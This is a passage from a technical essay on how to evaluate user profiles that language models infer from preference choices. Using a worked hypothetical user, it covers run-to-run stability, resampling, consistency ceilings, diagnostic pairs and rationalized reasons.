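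Other models find patterns in noise. They write a confident profile for each random history, and a different one each time. They also follow reversals and swaps closely, so they can still get a high edit-response score if few of the relevant edits are random histories. Evaluators should therefore report the results for random histories separately.

The two failures need different remedies. Testing each reason against the recorded choices, as Findeis and colleagues did, can remove general expectations that the record contradicts. It is much less effective against patterns in noise, because those patterns fit the record. A developer can reduce them by collecting more choices and by allowing the model to answer "no pattern". One model can have both problems, for example if it always checks brevity first and stops there when brevity happens to fit.

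### Choices that Mara never made

The evaluator evens out the hedging in Mara's pairs, which removes the reason for her choices, but keeps the choices themselves. The correct reading of the edited history is then that she wants short answers. A model that writes this passes the test, but the statement is false because Mara doesn't care about length. If she had faced the edited pairs, she would have picked the shorter answer about half the time, and the chance of her picking it at least seven times out of eight would be only 3.5 percent.

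An edited history therefore tests how the inferring model uses evidence, not whether the profile is true of the person. The model that wrote Profile A could get a perfect score even if Profile A is false. It would write "wants long answers" when the evaluator reversed the choices, drop its statement about length when the evaluator evened out the lengths, and keep its original statement when only the order changed. To find out whether Profile A is true, the evaluator has to show Mara the rewritten pairs and let her choose again.

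## Repeating the inference to see whether the profile is stable

An inferring model can write different profiles from the same choice history, so some of the changes that an evaluator sees after an edit might have happened without it. To check, the evaluator repeats the inference on the same history and measures how much the profile varies. If only one of ten profiles of Mara contains "wants answers that commit", a developer shouldn't rely on that statement. If all ten contain it, the statement is stable but may still be false, since many false statements would also appear in all ten.

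### Four sources of variation

Profiles of the same person can differ for several reasons, and each needs its own comparison. The model picks its words partly at random, the evaluator may have used a different model or prompt, the history may contain some choices and not others by chance, or the person may have changed.

| Cause of the difference | What the evaluator keeps the same | What the evaluator changes |
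|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | History, model and prompt | Nothing; the model runs again |
| Model or prompt | History | The model, or the wording of the prompt |
| Sample of choices | Model and prompt | Which of the recorded choices the model reads |
| Change in the person | Model, prompt and number of choices | The dates or situations the choices come from |

Random sampling affects the results of all four comparisons, so the evaluator should run each version several times. Suppose two profiles inferred from the same history share 80 percent of their statements on average, while two profiles inferred from different halves of it share 50 percent. The extra 30 points of disagreement then come from the choice of which half to use. Many models have a setting that nearly removes random sampling. Using it would raise the 80 percent towards 100, but the history would not support the statements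 any better.

Researchers often vary several things at once. Ryan and colleagues run their pipeline on ten random subsets of a user's history, so both sampling and the choice of subset can make the results differ. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), models selected the survey variables to include in a persona. The researchers ran most models 100 times, shuffled the order of the variables between runs, and built personas from the five variables the models selected most often. That is a sensible way to build a persona, but measuring the effect of order would also require runs with the order fixed.

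Taking the most frequent answer removes only the random part of the variation. If a model writes a false Profile A in 60 percent of runs and Profile B in the rest, A will be the majority answer across 100 runs about 97 percent of the time.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much written profiles of individual users vary from run to run, and the nearest evidence comes from other tasks. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played assigned characters with more or less pronounced signs of ADHD. Differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for about 7 percent of the variance in the characters' scores, and the choice of model accounted for at most 2.6 percent. But the models were given the personas and didn't have to infer them, and the percentages would have been higher if the characters had been more alike.

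*Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025) is closer to profile inference, because the language models it tested proposed statistical explanations for recorded choices. Over five runs of the same prompt, each model's explanations varied in how well they fitted the data, although the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. A single run could therefore give a poor idea of what a model can do.

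### Matching statements between runs

The evaluator has to match statements by meaning, as after an edit. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) shows how much this matters, though for collections of facts that a model writes from memory rather than for user profiles. Only about a third of the entries matched exactly in other runs, but at least half had a very close match in meaning.

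*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares inferred preferences with correct ones, using a method that an evaluator can also use to compare profiles from two runs. A model splits each preference into checklist items, then judges whether satisfying the other preference would cover each item fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). On 230 test items, GPT-4o's judgments agreed with the majority of human annotators at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.769, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison should go in both directions, because an assistant that always answers briefly satisfies "wants short answers at work", while one that is brief only at work doesn't fully satisfy "wants short answers".

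With more than two runs, the evaluator groups the matching statements and counts how many runs each group appears in. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a similar grouping step. A model reads people's choices in five independent passes and proposes ten reasons each time. Another pass then merges the near-duplicates, which in one experiment reduced about fifty proposals to twelve. An evaluator should also record how many passes produced each reason, since a reason from all five is more stable than a reason from one.

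Merging can also group statements that mean different things. Suppose four runs produce "wants short answers", "wants short, direct answers", "wants direct answers" and "wants answers that commit". Each statement is close to the next, so a model that merges neighbours could put all four in one group. The evaluator would then report perfect stability even though the runs had switched between Mara's two rival profiles.

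### Statements that recur for everyone

A model that calls every user "curious and practical" is perfectly stable. To correct for this, the evaluator also counts how often each statement appears in profiles of other people. If $r$ is the share of Mara's profiles that contain the statement, and $b$ is the share of other users' profiles that contain it, the corrected score is

$$d=\frac{r-b}{1-b}.$$

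It is 0 when the statement is no more common for Mara than for anyone else, and 1 when the statement appears in all of her profiles but not in all of other people's. The next table gives invented figures.

| Statement | In Mara's profiles | In other users' profiles | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants accurate answers | 95% | 94% | 0.17 |
| Wants short answers | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Wants answers that commit | 60% | 10% | 0.56 |

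The statement that recurs most often has the lowest score. If "curious and practical" appears in every profile of every user, the formula divides zero by zero, and repeating the inference can't show whether the model learned anything about Mara.

Cohen's kappa makes the same kind of correction for agreement between two raters. *PairPref* (2026) contains an extreme case in which one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5 percent of the items, but two people with those acceptance rates would be expected to agree that often by chance, so kappa was 0.

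A low corrected score means the model could have written the statement without reading Mara's choices, though the statement may still be true. In a related setting, *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) gave each simulated character 300 repeated personality tests, then used the results in separate experiments on how stable and how identifiable the characters were.

### Resampling Mara's choices

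The simplest way to test whether a profile depends on particular choices is to leave out one choice at a time. If the evaluator drops any of Mara's first six pairs, Profiles A and B stay tied. But dropping pair 7 puts B ahead by four to one, and dropping pair 8 puts A ahead by the same odds, as with the model that ignored choices it classed as incoherent. A single choice can therefore determine whether the evidence favours the true profile or the false one.

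Another method, the bootstrap, draws eight pairs at random from Mara's eight and puts each one back before the next draw. Some pairs then appear more than once, and others don't appear at all. Profile A leads if pair 7 comes up more often than pair 8, and B leads if pair 8 comes up more often. They tie if both come up equally often, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{8!}{k!\,k!\,(8-2k)!}\left(\tfrac18\right)^{2k}\left(\tfrac68\right)^{8-2k}\approx 0.29.$$

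Each profile therefore leads in about 35.5 percent of samples. A model that read these samples carefully would often infer different profiles from different samples, and the evaluator should conclude that the history doesn't contain enough evidence to choose between the profiles.

The evaluator can also split the history into two random halves of four pairs. Pairs 7 and 8 land in different halves with probability 4/7 (57 percent), and the two halves then support opposite profiles. Otherwise the profiles tie in both halves, so no split produces the same winner in both.

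Both methods have drawbacks. A bootstrap sample of Mara's history contains only about five different pairs on average, and a model may treat a repeated pair as emphasis or as a copying error. Half a history supports fewer statements than a whole one, so profiles from two halves will usually agree less than profiles from two full histories would.

Different samples can also produce different reasons that make nearly the same predictions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives a clear example, using numerical weights instead of written statements. When the researchers repeated the fully trained fit with different random seeds, the population-level weights were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). But when they split 941 users into two halves and fitted each half, the similarity was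 only 0.37. The two sets of weights still gave highly correlated scores to new answers (0.92), and both predicted about 67 percent of the new choices from one of the halves.

This may be because attributes of the answers often occur together, as brevity and commitment do for Mara, so different weights favour mostly the same answers. An evaluator who only repeated the inference on the same data, or only compared the accuracy of the predictions, would have missed the problem.

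### Stable profiles that are wrong

Suppose a model reads Mara's original eight choices 100 times and writes "wants short answers" every time. Her choices support both profiles equally, so they can't explain why the model always picks this one. The consistency probably comes from its prior assumptions about people in general.

Resampling doesn't always expose this. If Mara's history contained only pairs 1 to 6, both profiles would fit every bootstrap sample perfectly, and a model that favoured brevity would write Profile A each time. The profile would look perfectly stable, because no sample can contain a contrast that is missing from the history.

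The best evidence that models can be stable and wrong about individuals comes from simulations of real people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A model then received each transcript and answered surveys as that person. In a 2026 revision, they ran the interview-based simulations of 200 participants twice with Claude Opus 5.5, and compared how consistent the simulations' answers were with how consistent the same people's answers were two weeks apart.

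| Task | Simulation gave the same answer in both runs | Person gave the same answer two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US attitudes and behaviour) | 96% | 80% |
| Personality questions | 92% | 58% |
| Economic games | 89% | 53% |

The simulations were far more consistent than the people they represented, but on the General Social Survey they matched the person's answer only 69 percent of the time. The gap between consistency and accuracy was larger in the economic games, in which people decide how much money to share or contribute. Simulated choices from the two runs correlated at 0.84 with each other, but at only 0.11 with the participants' choices. Participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44, so the games measured lasting differences between people that the simulations mostly missed.

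Some of the stable answers were generic. When the model received only a person's demographic details, its answers matched those of a simulation given no information about the person 75 percent of the time, and matched the person's own answers 61 percent of the time. With the interview and the person's other survey answers, the figures were 64 and 73 percent. This comparison is also useful for written profiles, because it shows whether the extra information moved the model's answers towards the person's or left them close to its default.

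### People who want different things in different situations

Profiles inferred from different parts of a user's history can differ even when the model has made no mistake. Kim and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants help with a paper. The researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, who has objected to computational ones, but computational methods when writing with Dr. Park, who favours them. Two halves of this person's history could produce contradictory profiles that are each correct about the sessions they came from. Averaging them into "likes a mixture of methods" would be wrong for both papers.

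CUPID contains 756 such histories, each with eight earlier conversations between a simulated user and an assistant, followed by a new request. A model has to infer which preference applies to the request. None of the ten models exceeded 50 percent precision (the share of the inferred preference that was right) or 65 percent recall (the share of the correct preference that the model found). The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49 percent precision and 65 percent recall. Given only the relevant conversations, it reached 70 and 85 percent, so much of the difficulty lay in identifying them.

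These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. A language model also created the users, some with deliberately conflicting preferences, so the results can't show how often real people's preferences conflict like this.

Kim and colleagues were surprised to find that most of the models did best on histories in which the user's preference had changed over time. Further analysis suggested that the models prioritized recent conversations, and in these histories the relevant conversations tended to come last. This tendency helps when preferences change but hurts when the latest conversation is about something else. An evaluator can detect it by moving the relevant conversations to different positions, if the order carries no real information about the user.

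To separate real change from chance, the evaluator compares a split by date or situation with random splits of the same size. If profiles from January and June differ no more than profiles from random halves, the history gives no sign of a change. Mara's history is too short for this test because random halves of it favour opposite profiles 57 percent of the time. A difference between her choices at work and at home would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference in her preferences. Recent behaviour can also shift without a change in taste, which may be why Deezer's listeners rated profiles based on a month and on a year of history about equally.

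### How often people repeat their own choices

People's choices also vary when their preferences have not changed, which limits how well any profile can predict those choices. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, call this swapping error, where a person prefers one of two options but with some probability reports the other. If $p$ is the probability that the person picks the option she prefers, a perfect profile will correctly predict a fraction $p$ of her choices, so $p$ is the consistency ceiling.

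Nobody can observe $p$ directly, but an evaluator can show a person the same pair twice and record how often she repeats her choice. She does so when she picks her preferred option both times or makes the same mistake both times. If the mistakes are independent and equally likely, the probability of a repeat is

$$c=p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

Solving for the larger value of $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}.$$

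For Mara, $p=0.8$, so she repeats 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of her choices. Conversely, an evaluator who measured $c=0.68$ would calculate $(1+\sqrt{0.36})/2=0.8$.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also reports 68 percent consistency for real people judging AI answers. Ten participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons. Clayton and colleagues found slightly higher consistency when people chose between two described options, such as political candidates, and repeated the same task moments later.

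| Repeated choices | Same choice | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, first judged slightly better | 59% | 71% |
| AI answers, first judged much better | 74% | 85% |
| AI answers, all | 68% | 80% |
| Described options, moments apart | about 75% | about 85% |

Survey answers vary similarly. According to *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026), researchers have found for at least 75 years that about a quarter of respondents change their answer when asked the same question twice.

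The ceilings are rough estimates. With 75 comparisons, the 68 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent, which puts the ceiling between 69 and 88 percent. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer counted as a disagreement, so they might have been more consistent if forced to choose. People who remember their first answer may repeat it deliberately, which would make the estimated ceiling too high.

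The formula also overestimates the ceiling when some choices are harder than others. Suppose a person always picks her preferred option in half the pairs and picks at random in the other half. She repeats 75 percent of her choices, and the formula gives a ceiling of 85 percent. But even a perfect profile could predict only 75 percent of her choices, because it would get all the easy pairs right and half of the random ones. Calculating separate ceilings for strong and slight preferences, as in the table, reduces this error.

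*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a check that doesn't require repeated pairs. Someone who prefers the first of three answers to the second, and the second to the third, should also prefer the first to the third. This avoids the problem of memory, but it detects mistakes less easily. If Mara picked her preferred answer 80 percent of the time in each of three such pairs, her choices would contradict each other in 16 percent of triples. The rate for someone choosing at random is 25 percent, so it takes many triples to tell the two apart.

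### Scoring a profile against the ceiling

Park and colleagues accounted for people's inconsistency by dividing a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. In the original 2024 study, simulations based on interviews matched 68.85 percent of participants' answers to the General Social Survey, and participants repeated 81.25 percent of their own answers two weeks later. The normalized accuracy was 0.85.

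Simulations given a model's bullet-point summary of the interview scored 0.83, which is encouraging for written profiles. Those given a short paragraph that participants had written about themselves scored only 0.70, about the same as those given demographic details (0.71). Much of the difference may come from the amount of information, since the summaries covered a two-hour interview.

Random guessing would have matched about 27 percent of the answers, for a normalized accuracy of 0.33, and a perfect profile could score above 1, so a score of 0.85 does not mean 85 percent of the best possible result. A perfect profile could exceed 1 because always predicting a person's usual answer can match more of their choices than they match themselves when they answer again. For example, a perfect profile of Mara would predict 80 percent of her choices, while she repeats only 68 percent, so its normalized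 accuracy would be 1.18.

For choices between two options, it is clearer to measure how far a profile gets from guessing to the ceiling:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-0.5}{\text{ceiling}-0.5}.$$

A perfect profile then scores 1 and guessing scores 0. But when brevity and commitment nearly always go together, Profile A predicts 77 percent of Mara's new choices and scores 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, even though its explanation of them is wrong.

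## Whether the stated reasons predict new choices

Profile A can come close to the ceiling with a false explanation, so it matters which new choices the evaluator uses to test a profile. The weakest test is whether the whole profile improves predictions of held-out choices, which are real choices the inferring model never saw. A stronger test is whether adding a single reason improves the predictions, or removing it worsens them. The strongest test uses diagnostic pairs to compare the reason with rival reasons.

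### What to compare the predictions with

A predictor, usually another language model, uses the profile to predict which option the person will choose. The predictor can also draw on general patterns in what people like, so a high score may have little to do with the profile. The next table gives invented results for one user.

| What the predictor reads | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No profile | 60% |
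| Another user's profile | 62% |
| An average user's profile | 67% |
| The user's own profile | 72% |
| Consistency ceiling | 80% |

The user's own profile raises the score by 12 points over using no profile. A description of the average user raises it by 7, so only 5 of the 12 points come from information specific to this user. The ceiling is 13 points above the score with the average profile, and the user's own profile closes 38 percent of that gap. Comparing it with another user's profile shows whether any personal-sounding text would have worked as well. But this comparison can exaggerate the benefit of the right profile, because a stranger's profile may make the predictor less accurate.

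*UXBench Pro* (2026) shows why the comparison is still needed. An evaluator who hadn't seen the user's profile preferred an assistant's response written without the profile in 62.5 percent of comparisons. When the evaluator could see the profile, the figure fell to 54.8 percent. Using a scrambled profile removed 57 percent of that drop, which suggests that the remaining 3 points or so came from having any profile to read.

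*PRIME* (2025) found that every measure of accuracy fell when the system was given another user's profile, even the most similar user's. But the researchers also swapped in model weights tuned to the other user, so the profile text may account for only part of the drop.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much predictive information remains when a model turns a person's ratings, such as whether a comment is toxic, into a profile. The model read some of the person's ratings and described the values behind them, and a smaller model used this description to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers had trained the smaller model on data from other people, both with and without such profiles.

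They defined the information in a profile as the reduction in prediction error that it brings:

$$I(V)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,V).$$

Here $X$ is the item, $Y$ is the person's rating and $V$ is the profile. $H$ is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave to the person's actual rating. Suppose that probability is always 0.50 without a profile, 0.60 with one and 0.65 with the original examples. Then $H$ is 1, 0.74 and 0.62 bits, respectively. The profile lowers $H$ by 0.26 bits and the examples lower it by 0.38, so the profile keeps about 69 percent of the examples' information about the ratings.

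In the real data, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70 percent of the information on each of the four large datasets. Of the five datasets with demographic details, the profiles contained more information than those details on all but a survey of American political opinions. This is good evidence that short written profiles can be predictive. However, only three of the four large datasets concerned real people, because the fourth treated individual values and duties as raters. The one dataset of preferences between chatbot answers was too small for a firm conclusion.

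The 70 percent is also a share of the information the predictor could use from the examples. It doesn't mean that 70 percent of the profile was true. Sorensen and colleagues tried assigning each person whichever of eight shared profiles best fitted their earlier ratings. On toxicity and political opinions, the shared profiles predicted about as well as individual ones. An individual profile could therefore get many personal details wrong without losing predictive accuracy. The researchers warn that several values can fit the same ratings, and that the model may choose among them arbitrarily.

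### When the profile contains the answers

Leakage occurs when a profile repeats details of the items it is tested on. Suppose a man once chose an answer about sourdough that recommended a cast-iron pot, and his profile mentions the pot. If a test pair contains the same answer, the predictor can pick it by matching the mention of the pot. The prediction would be correct even if the profile's explanation, that he "values traditional methods", were false.

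Even when the history is split by date, a persona can still predict later choices by repeating details from earlier ones. Choi and colleagues, for example, inferred personas from a month of web searches, then ranked the searches people might make in the following week by how closely the text of each resembled the persona. If someone looks up the same bank every week, a persona that names the bank will do well without explaining anything about the person.

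An evaluator should remove repeated and nearly identical items from the test, and preferably test on topics that don't appear in the history. It also helps to test a version of the profile that keeps the names and other details but leaves out the reasons. If that version predicts equally well, the reasons weren't responsible for the result.

Choices also stop being new once a developer has used them to select a profile. Ryan and colleagues select the best of ten batches of reasoning, often on just one or two choices. With two, the chance that at least one of ten independent guessers gets both right is

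$$1-(1-0.25)^{10}\approx 0.94.$$

Those choices can help a developer to choose a profile, but an evaluator needs others to find out how good it is.

### Testing one reason at a time

Even a fair test of the whole profile can't show which statements are responsible for the result. The evaluator can remove one statement at a time and see how much worse the predictions become. But if a profile contains both "wants short answers" and "values brevity", removing either one changes little, because the other still gives the predictor the same information. Adding each statement by itself to an empty profile avoids this problem, but then both appear useful when one would have been enough. The evaluator should run both tests, and also remove similar statements together.

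Liu and colleagues score single records from a user's history, and an evaluator could score single statements the same way. They measure how much a record helps, then subtract the average help from similar records of other users put in its place. The score counts only if the complete history does better than no history. Otherwise a harmful history could get credit merely because the replacements were even worse.

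Some reasons apply to only a few choices, so *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports two figures for each reason. Coverage is the share of choices the reason applies to, and accuracy is the share of those choices it predicts correctly. If "dislikes jokes" applies to 40 of 200 new pairs and predicts 28 of them correctly, it has 20 percent coverage and 70 percent accuracy.

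The reasons in that study came from many people's pooled choices between AI answers. Findeis and colleagues tested each reason on the choices their method was trying to reconstruct, whereas Clifford and colleagues measured coverage and accuracy on held-out choices. They also selected up to 30 reasons that together did best on the training choices, and used a majority vote among them to predict each choice. The predictions were right for 69.5 percent of the training choices but only 60.7 percent of new ones, so some of the reasons had evidently fitted the training choices by luck.

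Refining the reasons didn't improve predictions of new choices much either. The researchers had a model discard weak reasons and rewrite mediocre ones, using examples where each reason had succeeded or failed. In one representative case, this raised both coverage and accuracy. But when a language model used the whole list to predict new choices, its average accuracy across all the datasets and models rose only from 64.5 to 65.5 percent. Reasons can overlap or conflict, so the accuracy of the whole list isn't the sum of their separate scores.

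Users can also add or remove reasons. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, some participants kept or deleted individual inferences that the system had drawn from their choices. These edits made predictions of held-out choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate for moral dilemmas, but made no significant difference for movies (−0.7 points). Participants still clearly preferred the movie summaries that used their edits. When participants instead adjusted how strongly each inference applied, predictions improved for both dilemmas and movies. Like the Deezer ratings, the movie result from the keep-or-delete version shows that users can prefer a description that doesn't predict their choices any better.

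### Comparing stated and fitted weights

A profile may include the right reasons but give them the wrong weights. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared stated weights with actual decisions for language models making medical diagnoses. The results are not about users, but the method would work for people.

Each model estimated the probability that a patient was ill. In a separate prompt, it diagnosed illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then calculated which penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals best explained the decisions, and asked the model to state its own penalties.

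Suppose the probability of illness is 30 percent and the penalty for a false alarm is 1. If the penalty for a missed illness is 4, diagnosing illness has an expected penalty of 0.7 and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 1.2, so the model should diagnose illness. If the model's stated penalty for a missed illness is only 2, ruling out illness has an expected penalty of 0.6, so the model should rule it out. Diagnosing illness would then contradict the model's stated penalties.

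The costs that the models stated for each task matched between 24 and 58 percent of their decisions, depending on the model, while the fitted costs matched between 61 and 82 percent. This comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers scored them on the same decisions they used to calculate them. The advantage is probably small, since there were only three costs to fit. Still, an evaluator studying a user should fit the weights on some of the user's choices and test both the fitted and the stated weights on the rest.

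But fitted weights don't solve Mara's problem. If brevity and commitment always go together in her history, a statistical model can't separate their effects any better than the inferring model can.

### Ten pairs that separate Mara's profiles

When the shorter answer is also the less hedged one, Profiles A and B both give a probability of 0.8 that Mara will choose it. The odds between the profiles therefore stay the same whichever answer she chooses. A thousand such choices could show that both profiles predict well, but the odds would still be one to one, as they were after her first eight choices.

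Now suppose Mara sees ten diagnostic pairs, each with a short hedged answer and a longer committed one. She chooses the committed answer nine times. With an error rate of one in five, the odds in favour of Profile B are

$$\frac{0.8^9\times0.2}{0.2^9\times0.8}=4^8=65{,}536.$$

More generally, if she chooses the committed answer $k$ times out of $n$, the odds in favour of B are $4^{2k-n}$ to 1. We should expect her to choose it eight times out of ten on average, which would still favour B by 4,096 to 1. The chance that she makes enough mistakes for the odds to be even or favour A is about 3 percent.

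The figure of 65,536 depends on the error rate. If Mara made mistakes two times in five on these pairs, the same nine choices would favour B by only about 26 to 1. The odds also compare B only with A. If Mara had no preference between such answers and picked at random, the probability of her exact choices would be $0.5^{10}$, and the odds for B over random choice would be just 27 to 1. Her choices are therefore much weaker evidence that B fully explains them than that B explains them better than A.

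If the two profiles predict different choices for only one ordinary pair in 20, Mara would have to make about 200 ordinary choices to see ten such pairs.

Small effects need many choices even when every pair is relevant. To tell 60 percent accuracy from guessing, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an evaluator needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\times\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2\approx194$$

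choices. For 80 percent accuracy, about 20 are enough. Few users would make 194 choices for a test, so researchers usually combine the results of many users. That can show whether a method writes useful profiles on average, but not whether Mara's profile is right.

### Building the pairs

Before Mara sees anything, the evaluator writes down what each profile predicts. The evaluator then takes a question she might really ask and writes four answers to it: short and committed, short and hedged, long and committed, and long and hedged.

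| Pair | If only length matters | If only commitment matters | If both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, committed or long, hedged | Short, committed | Short, committed | Short, committed |
| Short, hedged or long, committed | Short, hedged | Long, committed | Depends on which matters more |
| Short, committed or long, committed | Short | No preference | Short |
| Short, committed or short, hedged | No preference | Committed | Committed |

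Only the pairs in the second row set A against B. Even if Mara chooses the long, committed answer, she may like short answers but care more about commitment. Pairs that differ only in length can show whether length matters to her at all.

Rewriting can introduce new differences, as can editing the choice history. If a longer answer adds useful facts, Mara may choose it for those facts, and a short answer that hedges may look careless.

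If the committed answer is also the warmer one in all ten pairs, "wants warm answers" predicts the same choices as Profile B. The odds between those two profiles then stay even, however strongly the choices favour B over A. Suppose instead that the evaluator makes the committed answer warmer in five pairs and cooler in the other five, and the user chooses the committed answer in nine of the ten. The odds then favour B over the warmth profile by 64 to 1 if the committed answer was cooler in the exception, or by 1,024 to 1 if it was warmer.

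The evaluator can't balance every attribute, but can ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to list the differences they notice between the answers. Using several writers also helps, since they are less likely than a single writer to introduce the same accidental difference every time. The evaluator should also vary the order of the answers, in case Mara tends to pick the first one.

Existing pairs avoid the problems of rewriting, though the two items in a pair may differ in many other ways. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the computer picked pairs for each participant from a large pool, giving priority to pairs that the participant hadn't seen and for which two preference models made different predictions, at least one with high confidence. Participants then rated how accurate a model's predicted choice was, and on average they rated the models that used their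 edits higher.

That is close to a diagnostic test, but participants saw the prediction before judging it, which could have influenced them. Each person also rated only one prediction from each model, on different pairs, so the result is weak evidence about any individual. A stricter version would have participants choose before seeing the prediction. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the separate reasons in one person's written profile.

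### True reasons that rarely matter, and false ones that predict

These tests can reject a true reason if it applies to few choices. A woman may dislike jokes in answers about illness, but if only one in fifty of her choices involves such a joke, stating this reason would raise overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points even if it raised accuracy on those choices from 50 to 80 percent. The evaluator should therefore score a reason on the choices to which it applies, and create more of them if necessary.

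A reason can also apply often without changing the predicted choice. Suppose a user has a Bradley–Terry weight of 1.39 for commitment and 0.4 for warmth. She picks the more committed answer with probability $\sigma(1.79)\approx0.86$ if it is also warmer, and $\sigma(0.99)\approx0.73$ if it is cooler. The committed answer is the best prediction in both cases, so adding "likes warmth" to her profile wouldn't change either prediction.

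The statement is still true, and the evaluator can detect this in two ways. One is to score the predictor's probabilities, as Sorensen and colleagues did, and not just whether its guess was right. The other is to use pairs that are equal in commitment and differ only in warmth. The user would pick the warmer answer in about 60 percent of those pairs, and establishing a preference this weak could take 194 choices. Ten choices are too few to conclude that the reason is false.

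The converse problem is a false reason, such as Profile A, that predicts well only until conditions change. If brevity and commitment go together in a share $c$ of new pairs, Profile A's accuracy is

$$0.8c+0.2(1-c)=0.2+0.6c.$$

If they go together in 95 percent of pairs, this gives the familiar 77 percent. The result falls to 65 percent if they go together in 75 percent of pairs, and to 50 percent, no better than guessing, if they go together in half.

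Profile A may be adequate for a system that only ranks existing answers, as long as the short answers are also the ones that commit to a position. But an assistant that uses the profile to write new answers will try to make them short, and the easiest sentence to cut may be the one that commits to a position. Using the profile would then break the correlation between brevity and commitment that made it look accurate.

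In the medical experiments, predictions failed when conditions changed. Yamin and colleagues used the weights fitted to each model's decisions to predict how much those decisions would improve if the model received the correct probability of illness. The predicted and actual improvements had a slightly negative correlation (−0.26). Receiving a probability also made the models act as if deferring was worse than before. Weights that describe past decisions well can therefore be a poor guide to decisions in a new situation.

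### When the predictor ignores the profile

If a profile fails to improve predictions, the predictor may be at fault. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) found a clear case in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, when they repeated the work of Ramos and colleagues on profiles written from reviews. The recommender predicted a user's rating of a film from the user's profile and the film's details. It did well in the kind of evaluation used in the original work, and changing the profile clearly changed its output.

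The profile mostly moved the ratings of all films up or down together. In a test with 25 profiles and 24 items, it accounted for about 48 percent of the variation in predicted ratings. The interaction between profile and item, which allows a system to recommend different films to different people, accounted for only 4.1 percent when the recommender was given titles alone and 16.1 percent when it was also given descriptions. When the researchers replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime thrillers, predicted ratings rose slightly for romance, action and crime films, with no significant difference between the genres.

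For each of 200 users, Mamie and van den Bergh also mixed one film the user had liked with 99 the user had never reviewed. The recommender ranked the liked film above 54 percent of the others when it saw only titles, and above 51 percent when it saw descriptions. Ranking films by popularity, with no information about the user, achieved 70 percent. A method trained to rank items from people's past activity reached 81 percent, so the data did contain patterns to learn. The researchers attribute the recommender's poor result to its training, which was to predict ratings rather than rank films, so the result is not evidence that the profiles were false.

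An evaluator can check whether the predictor is at fault by testing it on a simulated user who follows a known rule, such as choosing the committed answer four times in five, and giving it that rule as the profile. If the predictor still can't predict the choices, a poor result with Mara's profile isn't evidence against the profile. Replacing the rule with its opposite should also reverse the predictions. If the predictor passes both checks but does badly on Mara's diagnostic pairs, the profile is the more likely cause.

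Sorensen and colleagues ran a related check on their own predictor. They showed Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted ratings and asked it to match them. Gemini was right 80 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictor was therefore responding to what the profiles meant. But the researchers had picked the profiles that changed the predictions most, so smaller differences between profiles might still have had little effect.

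The opposite error is to credit the profile with the predictor's own knowledge. Clifford and colleagues gave the same reasons to a language model and to a simple majority vote, and the two made the same prediction only 73 percent of the time. The language model was about 4 points more accurate on new choices. The researchers suggest that it filled gaps in the reasons with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy didn't come from the reasons.

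Different language models also interpret the same reason differently. When two models agreed that a reason applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72 percent of the time, while one model asked repeatedly agreed with itself about 80 percent of the time. An evaluator should therefore try more than one predictor and compare each one's scores with and without the profile. If "wants answers that commit" predicts Mara's choices with one predictor but not another, the evaluator should ask both predictors which answer in each pair commits more before deciding that the statement is false.

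## How often fluent profiles are rationalizations

An evaluator can test whether one of Mara's stated reasons is a rationalization, but a developer who writes profiles for millions of people also needs to know how common rationalizations are. Nobody seems to have measured this for profiles inferred from preference choices, although the literature is so large and recent that such a study would be easy to miss. The closest published measurements count unsupported claims, and their results range from 2 percent to about 80 percent, largely because they count different things.

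### What the rate would have to count

The rationalization rate is the share of tested reasons that fail on new choices to which they apply, counting only reasons that fit the old choices. A reason that doesn't fit the old choices is an ordinary mistake, which the developer could find without new choices. The rate also excludes claims such as "lives in Seattle", because they aren't reasons for choosing anything.

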